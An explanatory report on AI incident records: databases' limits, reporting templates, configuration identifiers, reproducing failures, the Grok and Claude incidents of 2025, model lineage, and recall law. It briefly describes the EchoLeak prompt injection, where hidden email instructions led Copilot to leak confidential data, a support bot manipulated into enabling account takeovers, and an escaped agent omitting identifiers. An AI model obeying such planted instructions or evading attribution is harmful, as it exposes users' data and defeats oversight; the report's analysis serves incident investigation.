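The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of harm and severity. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. A pilot check described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only 10 incidents, enough to catch gross errors but not to measure accuracy on rare categories.

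### Why a rising count is hard to read

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford figures quoted by Globaia. The OECD monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That comes to nearly 4,000 a year, about 11 times the AI Incident Database's total. Both drew on the same year's events, so most of the difference must come from their search methods and inclusion criteria.

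Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

count = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone records

In the earlier appliance assistant example, the count of dangerous replies doubled even though the failure rate halved, because use had grown. In a public database, the count would double again if journalists became twice as likely to report each case.

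The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to have received more press coverage recently but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

Changes in how incidents are collected are easier to document than changes in how often harm occurs. The AI Incident Database added 101 records from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, and 148 from May to July 2026. Atherton, the database's editor, warns in his *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that the May to July batch does not measure how often harm occurred. Reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo had prompted him to search the local press and work backwards, which produced a cluster of at least 15 records. Of the first 122 records in the batch, only 41 describe events dated within those three months,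 and one describes an event from 2020.

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that incident totals for past years keep changing. The most recent year is always the least complete.

In the MIT tracker, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but this could have happened without AI systems becoming more reliable. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, and a large increase in deepfake scams would shrink every other category's share even if ordinary malfunctions had become more common.

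Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the trend in harm and the trend in use separately, then sorting each problem into a category such as "escalating" or "receding", or marking it "unclassifiable". This works best where somebody measures use. McGregor gives the example of autonomous cars, which are becoming more common but safer per mile. For most chatbots, only the provider knows how much they are used.

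### Two chatbot records, field by field

Incident 1569 in the AI Incident Database, dated 28 March 2025, concerns a California man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. Incident 1510, dated 31 May 2026, concerns a Meta support bot that reportedly enabled attackers to take over well-known Instagram accounts. The table covers the fields in such a record.

| Field | What editors enter | What it reveals about the configuration |
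|---|---|---|
| Title | The system or company, and the harm | "GPT-4o" in one case, "Meta AI Support Bot" in the other |
| Date | The day of the event, or of the first harm | A rough clue to the version |
| Description | About 500 characters on the event, the AI's part in it and the harm | Perhaps one technical detail |
| Developer and deployer | Who built the system and who operated it | The companies, if known |
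| Harmed parties | A group or, sometimes, a named person | Nothing |
| Implicated systems | A product or model name and a general class, such as "chatbots" | The name, with no separate entry for the version |
| Attached reports | The full text of articles, court filings and official documents | Whatever a journalist or lawyer managed to find out |

The first record identifies the model family as GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed the model several times under that name. The sycophantic update that OpenAI rolled back came out in late April 2025, four weeks after the date on the record, so it can't explain an event in March. The date doesn't show which earlier version the man was using or when his conversations began. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026, and for GPT-4o the same assumption could be wrong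 over a period of weeks.

Readers can infer more about tools from the second record, because a bot that helps someone take over an account must have had some power over accounts. Outsiders are most likely to discover this part of a configuration because tools have visible effects. System prompts and fine-tuning leave no such trace, and the form has no field for either. A lawsuit may eventually reveal them, but a news article written in the first week rarely can.

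Readers often can't identify the company involved in an incident. Of the 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 that Chincholikar and Chawla examined, 398 had only individuals or generic actors such as "scammers" named in them, and 400 involved organisations that the researchers could not identify with enough confidence. Together these are 57% of the total. The database also has an entry for "unknown generative AI tools".

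OECD records have more categories but no more information about how the model was configured. One record, about scammers who used AI to imitate a victim's writing style, lists the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the system's autonomy and its task ("content generation"). These labels help someone looking for fraud cases, but they would be the same whether or not the model had working safeguards.

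### What official templates would add

Better forms could collect some of the missing information. In 2025, the OECD published a reporting framework with 29 criteria, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed components for a compulsory system, and the European Commission drafted its template. Sidhu and colleagues compared the information each would collect.

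| Subject | OECD | CSET | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | How people were using it, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents such as model cards, system cards and datasheets | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions |
| The cause | Whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left for the final report |
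| The harm | Type and severity | Also how often it occurs, whether it can be remedied and whether people could avoid the system | Type and severity |

The OECD also wants to know about a wide range of people affected, including children and businesses, while the Commission's template focuses on users.

Each approach misses important information about a language model. The Commission asks for the version, but a software firm might keep the same version number for the appliance assistant after a retailer adds a line to its instructions. A model card describes the model as its developer released it, so it can't include changes a customer made later. The OECD's questions about use and autonomy would identify the assistant as a customer-service tool but wouldn't reveal the instructions in its prompt.

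Sidhu and colleagues' own template comes closer, because it requires the model's name and version and has a field for connections to outside tools. It also lets reporters mark dates and some figures as known, estimated or unknown, so they don't have to present guesses as facts. But it has no specific entry for the system prompt or fine-tuning. A simple addition would be a configuration number that the software firm changes whenever it alters any layer. Readers could then tell whether two reports concern the same configuration without the firm having to publish its prompt.

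Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission does not define an incident's "end date", which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Anyone checking whether a fix worked needs both dates.

### What companies tell their investors

Another way to test the public record is to compare it with companies' regulatory filings. Of the 1,389 incidents, Chincholikar and Chawla found 307 involving companies that file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These incidents involved 21 companies, though Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of them. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the 12 months after each incident.

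| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant, matching both the technology and the kind of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. The few substantive disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings, such as reported impacts of about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business.

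The finding that filings rarely mention these incidents is solid. The researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in full and found no disclosures that their search had missed. Changing the search period or leaving out the companies with the most incidents made little difference. But securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and one person's injury may not affect a large company's value, so the result is not evidence that companies broke the law.

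The study also can't show how much the AI Incident Database leaves out, because it starts from incidents already in the database. Measuring that would require a second, independent list, such as a company's own records, and a count of how many of its entries had reached the database. There are reasons to expect big gaps. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users report too little. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English, and to miss harms inside private organisations.

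### Compulsory reports on medical devices

The US has long required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to medical devices. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, so AI medical devices offer a test of whether mandatory reporting produces better information.

*Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviews 429 reports about devices that use machine learning. It finds that 108 (25.2%) might involve the AI and that another 148 (34.5%) contain too little information to tell. The share of reports that might involve the AI is therefore between about 25% and 60%, even though the device in each report was known.

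Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, studied reports on about 950 AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging their safety. The report form is part of the difficulty, because MAUDE, the FDA's database of these reports, was developed around physical products, for which a reporter can name a cracked tube or a dead battery. A model that becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data has no broken part to name, and the doctor using it may see only an ordinary wrong diagnosis.

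These devices are also simpler to report on than the appliance assistant, because most have one narrow task and the manufacturer controls the software. A form that works poorly for them would work even worse for a product whose customers write part of its instructions.

### Compulsory reports on vehicle crashes

The closest thing to a compulsory AI incident database covers cars. In June 2021 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered car makers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough, for example if someone died or an airbag opened. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the worst crashes.

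Each report identifies the vehicle by make, model, year and identification number, and has separate fields for the automation's hardware and software versions. NHTSA can therefore check whether similar crashes involved the same software. The public sees less, because companies can ask the agency to keep the software version and the description of the crash confidential, as Tesla has often done.

The agency can also penalise companies for incomplete reports. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A volunteer editor who receives an incomplete account of a chatbot incident cannot penalise anyone for it.

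NHTSA's crash data don't include crash rates. Its first release, in 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months involving cars with driver assistance, 273 of them Teslas. Tesla had many more such cars on the road than most of its competitors, and its cars send data to the company automatically, so it learned of crashes that other makers might never hear about. NHTSA warned that the figures did not account for the number of vehicles or the miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage, so one can calculate a crash rate for its robotaxis, but comparing it with the rate for human drivers requires equally complete crash data for similar roads.

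A similar order for chatbots would need to define a trigger that a company can observe, such as a user's report of an injury. A crash is a visible event at a known time, but a company may never learn that someone followed its assistant's advice. The order would also need to name the chatbot's whole configuration, because the model version is only one part of it, while a car's software version fixes most of what the maker can change.

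### What the records are good for

A single record can reveal a kind of failure. A firm that gives its support bot access to customer accounts can read about the Instagram takeovers and test whether a stranger could persuade its own bot to hand over an account, without knowing how often this happens. An investigator can use a group of similar records as a reason to ask a company for logs, and the dates and attached reports suggest which logs to request.

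The records can't support a ranking of companies or models. Alphabet has 86 incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample and Microsoft has 35, but the two companies sell different products to different numbers of people and attract different amounts of press coverage. Atherton and McGregor caution that a high count may even come from the way editors have applied labels. The problem is worse for models, because many records don't identify the model involved.

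Incident databases also can't prove that a fix worked. Of the 11 chatbot records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 in its category for self-harm, violence and similar risks, at least eight describe events from 2025 or earlier, and seven of those involve ChatGPT or GPT-4o. Someone who judged OpenAI's October 2025 safety update by counting new records would see harm continuing into the following summer, although all seven events came before the update. Sorting by event date would avoid that mistake, but it would make the latest months look safe until lawsuits and articles about them appeared.

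Companies hold most of the information that could answer these questions. According to the AI Incident Database, many collect complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws that serve some of the same purposes as incident records, but don't call them incidents. Liability is one reason they avoid the term, since a list of known harms that helps engineers can also help a plaintiff's lawyer.

Confidential reporting could ease this conflict. In 2025 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, opened a site where companies can privately share incidents such as tampering with a model. But the site focuses on malicious acts, which companies find easier to admit than their own faults. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recommends making reports easier to file and collecting them from the whole supply chain. For the appliance assistant, that would mean accepting a report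 from the retailer that received the complaint, then asking the software firm which configuration was running that day.

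## Finding which part of a configuration caused a failure

Suppose the retailer does pass the complaint on, and an engineer at the software firm types the customer's message into the appliance assistant. It tells her to leave the burner off and call for help, and when she tries again she gets another safe answer. The customer may have been mistaken, but the developer may also have updated the weights since then, the retailer may have edited its instructions, or the online manual may have a new page. The engineer also left out the customer's earlier messages. Even with the same configuration and messages, if the assistant gives the dangerous reply in 2% of runs, 20 reruns will miss it about two times in three.

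The same weights can behave differently on different machines. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse. He said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software, so he could not see where drift could happen (quoted in Willison 2024). His argument depended on the software really being the same everywhere. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists reasons it may not be, including different chips, compiler optimisations, and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. In August 2025, a compiler fault and a routing error both made Claude's answers worse.

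### An identifier for the whole configuration

To rebuild what the customer used, the engineer needs a record of every layer, plus the conversation itself.

| Layer | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version, including any fine-tuning and the numerical precision |
| System prompt | The full text the model received, with the retailer's lines in place |
| Tools and documents | Their versions, the model's permissions, and what each tool returned |
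| Memory and conversation | Everything the model received before the bad reply |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, length limits and any random seed |
| Filters | Their versions and thresholds |
| Serving software | The software build, the type of chip and the server that handled the request |

Medical devices have a simpler solution, a unique device identifier with two parts. One part identifies the manufacturer and model, and the other identifies the batch, the single unit or the software version. A hospital with a faulty pump can read the code, and the manufacturer can look up how it made that pump. The manufacturer controls almost everything the code refers to, whereas a code for the appliance assistant would have to cover the work of three companies.

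The software firm could build such a code from a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one, so nobody would have to remember to update a version number. The firm would hash the prompt, settings, filters and tool versions together, attach the result to every reply, and keep one copy of the contents that produced each hash.

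A hash is also more sensitive than a device identifier. Under EU rules, device software needs a new model code only after a change that affects its performance, safety or intended use. A minor revision changes only the second part of the identifier. But correcting a spelling mistake changes a hash as much as adding a dangerous instruction does. Two complaints with different hashes may therefore have the same cause, and the engineer has to compare the stored contents to find out.

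The firm can't hash weights that it rents, so it has to trust the developer's version name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) observes that providers typically offer addresses that are supposed to keep serving one fixed version, and that outsiders rarely check. The paper describes a cheap statistical test for services that return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, but the test can distinguish that noise from a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. A firm that ran the test every night would know the date of an unannounced change, but not what the developer had changed.

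### What companies have to keep

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, carry out post-market monitoring and follow the system's operation (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Providers must keep the logs under their control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, notes in a guide to the Act that deployers have the same six-month minimum and that providers must keep technical documentation for ten years.

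Like the other requirements for high-risk systems, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the appliance assistant will remain outside them.

An event log can also comply with Article 12 and still be of little use for rebuilding a configuration. The article states the purposes of logging but prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a provider might log the time of each request without the prompt text. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, offers a more useful interpretation. It recommends logging each output with its surrounding details, giving every dataset an identifier, and numbering every training run so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced the model.

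A provider that keeps logs only for the six-month minimum could have deleted them by the time a harm that emerges through a lawsuit reaches a public database.

GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify what data frontier developers must preserve, rather than letting each company decide. It also wants more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something. The victim of a break-in may see only requests from a rented server, and nobody can look up the agent's configuration until they know which company to ask. Agents could attach an identifier to their requests, but an agent that has escaped its test environment might omit the identifier, so the developer would also need its own log of outgoing traffic.

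Some causes are organisational and won't appear in technical logs. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of design changes made after release, documented safeguards, and who had to approve what. They warn that current agents' memory systems may not support this kind of tracing.

### Rerunning the failure

With the records in hand, the engineer can treat the complaint as an experiment.

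1. She restores the configuration and replays everything the model received before the bad reply. If the system is an agent, she feeds it the recorded tool results so that it cannot act on live systems.
2. She runs the conversation many times and counts the failures. As with sampling live traffic, a failure rate of 2% calls for about 150 runs.
3. She swaps one layer for the version in a configuration that is known to be safe, leaves everything else alone, and repeats the runs. Then she puts that layer back and swaps the next.
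4. She compares the failure rates and confirms any difference with fresh runs.

Detecting a small difference in failure rates takes many runs. If 20 of 1,000 replies fail before a swap and 10 of 1,000 fail after it, the improvement could still be due to chance. If the restored configuration never fails, either the complaint was wrong or the records are incomplete, and the engineer may not be able to tell which.

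### When neither part fails alone

The two layers suspected of causing the appliance assistant's dangerous replies are the software firm's fine-tuning and the retailer's line about settling queries without an engineer's visit. The table gives invented counts of these replies in 1,000 runs.

| | Without the retailer's line | With the retailer's line |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's original model | 1 | 2 |
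| Fine-tuned model | 2 | 80 |

The failing configuration produces 79 more dangerous replies than the original model without the line. Fine-tuning alone adds one and the line alone adds one, so the other 77 occur only when the two are combined. Perhaps the model learned to suggest quick repairs from the old support chats, and the line led it to do so even when a customer smells gas.

Changing one layer at a time gives opposite results here depending on the starting configuration. If the engineer starts from the failing configuration, deleting the line or restoring the original model removes 78 failures, so the line and the model change each look like the whole cause. If she starts from the safe configuration, adding either one alone has almost no effect, so both look harmless.

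If either of two changes is enough to cause a failure, undoing one of them makes no difference, and the engineer can identify them only by adding each separately to the safe configuration. She should therefore test each change both ways, by undoing it in the failing configuration and by adding it to the safe one. With six layers, each in an old and a new version, this takes 14 sets of runs, including the two original configurations, compared with 64 for every possible combination. She can then test all the combinations of just the layers that mattered. This keeps the number of runs manageable, but could still miss a fault that depends on a more complicated combination.

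In this example, the failure comes from combining the fine-tuned model with the retailer's line. The model passes the software firm's tests, and the line is harmless with the original model, so each company can truthfully report that its part worked. Investigators of physical products usually look for a defective component, such as a cracked valve that fails its own test. Here it makes more sense to ask who could have tested the combination. The software firm could have, because it has the fine-tuned model and can read the retailer's instructions.

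Finding the cause also doesn't determine how to fix it. Deleting the line protects one retailer's customers, but the other 199 retailers could still write something similar. Retraining the model would protect all the retailers' customers, but it costs more and may change other behaviour.

Combinations of prompt changes have caused trouble in real products too. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation), and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. *An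 update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the harm to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes. It doesn't give separate results for each combination, so readers can't tell how much harm the instruction did alone.

### Sorting the possible causes for an agent

A failure involving an agent has more possible causes, because the agent chooses actions, uses tools and reads material that nobody at the company has seen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the methods that aviation investigators use for human error. It sorts causes into three groups and links each to the records that could confirm it.

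| Group | What it covers | Records most specific to it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent finds | User prompts, outside material, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Reasoning traces, replies and actions, which also help with the other two groups |

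System and contextual factors create the conditions for the failure, and a cognitive error comes just before the harm. The paper uses "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, involved system, contextual and cognitive factors. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was that the software around the model failed to filter the email, and the contextual factor was that the email sat in an inbox Copilot could read. The cognitive factor is uncertain. Copilot may have wrongly classified the hidden text as a request from its user, or it may have correctly classified the text as foreign and followed it anyway. Reasoning traces might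 settle this, though Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

Because such records are sensitive, Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact versions of the model and system, non-sensitive settings, and basic facts about each tool. The company would keep the complete logs, the change logs, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. In severe cases, investigators could get secure access to the model itself.

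When Ezell and colleagues published their paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage policies. It had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping data longer where mistakes would be costly, for example when agents help with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible under a zero-storage agreement.

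The framework produces hypotheses that investigators still have to test. For the fault in the appliance assistant, it would list fine-tuning and the system prompt as system factors. Only the reruns would show that neither does much harm without the other.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok answers in public, so users and journalists noticed quickly. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

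More than a day later, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the company's code review. It promised to tighten its checks, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* notes that the company gave no technical detail about what had changed. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI blamed the same change when Grok later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Without the altered text, outsiders couldn't check whether one instruction explained both failures.

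By July 2025 outsiders could read Grok's published prompt, but it led them to suspect the wrong line. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Anyone comparing the dates would have suspected that instruction.

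xAI blamed a different change, an update to code upstream of the bot that went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* relays xAI's explanation that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. xAI staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and ran ablations on the instructions, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2025). They singled out three lines, which told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the "politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. None of these was the line that outsiders had seen xAI add, so publishing a system prompt helps only if the bot receives no other instructions.

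xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. But Elon Musk, its owner, wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post. Both statements could be true if this was a fault of combination, in which the lines triggered the behaviour and a differently trained model would have followed them harmlessly. The ablations that xAI described varied the instructions and not the model, so they can't settle this.

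xAI published no share of replies affected in either month. The best indication of scale comes from a letter by members of Congress, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which counts more than 100 repetitions of one neo-Nazi trope within an hour.

Later that July, web search results caused a related failure in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke. Willison recorded that xAI adjusted the prompt and put the changes on GitHub, so this time outsiders could at least read them.

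### Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the serving layer that overlapped in time.

| Fault | When | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September, with the last repairs by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
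| A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips put stray characters, such as Thai, into English replies | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4, and Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August; Anthropic gave no share |
| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and probably some Sonnet 4; Anthropic gave no share |

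The routing error shows why reports about one model can conflict. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. For Sonnet 4, the error peaked at 0.18% of requests through Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004% through Google's. Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. At the initial misrouting rate, an engineer who resubmitted a bad request in a new session would have reached a correct server 99.2% of the time and seen nothing wrong.

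Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because, it says, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final score hardly changes. The small share of traffic affected would also have hidden the problem. If eight questions in a 1,000-question test had gone to the wrong servers and Claude had failed all eight, the score would have dropped by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Users noticed the faults before Anthropic did. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but staff did not immediately connect the complaints to the change. Privacy controls also slowed the search for the faults, because they kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

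The compiler fault surfaced partly because of a combination of changes. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for an occasional error. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had masked. The same prompt could then succeed in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic reversed the update for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault there.

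The company has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the servers that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. The criticism seems fair for the compiler fault, because a unit test could have compared the faulty calculation with an exact one. A unit test would not have caught the routing error, in which each server may have worked as intended but received the wrong requests.

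Outsiders could see stray characters in the replies they received and compare dates with Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025). They could not verify the percentages in the company's postmortem. InfoQ repeats the 16% figure, but it comes from that same postmortem.

Despite better monitoring, Anthropic had another confusing episode in spring 2026. A change to Claude Code on 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic could quickly rule out the model and its servers, because customers who used the model directly did not have the problem. Finding the fault still took more than a week. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning made the fault harder to reproduce. The length limit and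 a lower default for reasoning effort affected other users at other times, so the complaints looked like one general decline. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public uses.

### The parentage of a fine-tuned model

Anthropic knew which model it was running, but a firm that downloads a model from Hugging Face may not know what it was built from, since it may be a modified copy of another modified copy. To test whether fine-tuning caused a failure, an investigator needs the model as it was before that fine-tuning. Uploaders can name that earlier model in the "base_model" field of the model card.

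Many don't write a card at all. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which maps family trees across some two million models on the site, found a card for 67.04% of them. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how much a card's text helps when the field is missing, by removing the field from the cards of 2,055 models with known parents, nearly all of them fine-tuned. A simple program that picked out model names from the remaining text found the right parent in 54.3% of cases. Neither figure gives the share of models whose parent is unrecorded, because a card can omit the parent, and the 2026 test included only models whose parents were known.

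Configuration files can fill some of the gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares the files of parent models with those of the models derived from them to see which settings change, although some files were missing, private or deleted. These files mostly describe a network's structure, which fine-tuning usually doesn't change, so several models derived from the same parent may match equally well. Comparing the weights gives stronger evidence if the investigator can get both sets.

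Even a correct name may not identify the parent model, because its owner can upload new weights under the same name. If the software firm had built the appliance assistant on a downloaded model, it would need to have saved a hash of the parent's weights as well as the fine-tuned model's. Otherwise the engineer could rerun the fine-tuned model with and without the retailer's line, but she could not be sure she was comparing it with the right parent.

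## Rollback, withdrawal and recall

Once the software firm has traced the dangerous advice to one retailer's line combined with its own fine-tuned model, it has to choose a correction. For some products, the law also specifies what the firm must do, whom it must tell and how quickly.

### What the words mean in law

The AI Act, as consolidated by Osborne Clarke, defines a recall as any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recalling cookers from people's kitchens is a separate job from withdrawing those still in a warehouse, but the two measures nearly coincide for a hosted assistant, because switching off the service disables it for existing customers and ends supply to new ones. The definition of recall also covers only systems "made available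 to deployers". People who use a chatbot privately are not deployers under the Act, so the definition fits consumer chatbots poorly.

American law uses "recall" more broadly. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | Repairing the product where it is | Stopping further supply | Getting it back or ending its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Corrective action | Withdrawal | Recall, which includes disabling |
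| US medical devices | Correction | Usually part of the recall; "market withdrawal" means action over a minor violation or none | Removal |
| US vehicles | Recall, with a free repair | Dealers may not sell affected new cars until someone repairs them | Recall, with a replacement or refund |

Correcting or removing a medical device counts as a recall if the device violates the law and the FDA could take legal action over it. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, though the agency can order one if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA, the road safety agency, and the cars' owners, then fix the defect for free. An over-the-air software update is enough, so a recall can cover two million cars without any owner having to visit a garage.

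NHTSA does not treat every odd behaviour as a defect. In July 2026 it closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### What EU authorities can order

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities. Article 20 does not require the provider to inform the developer of the underlying model. The July 2026 amendments deferred Article 20, so it will not apply before December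 2027.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a national authority that suspects an AI system presents a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country, and the Commission and other member states then have three months to object.

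The appliance assistant would probably escape both articles. An authority could evaluate it after a customer was burned, but would find few rules it could have broken, because most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The EU's general product safety law might cover it, although lawyers could dispute whether a chat service on a retailer's website is a product.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. As with serious incidents, the Act defines recall only for systems and not for models. It is therefore unclear whether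 recalling a model would mean only switching off the provider's own service or also pursuing the copies that customers have fine-tuned or downloaded.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The Commission has since sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. At this stage, the companies have to supply information but not change or withdraw anything.

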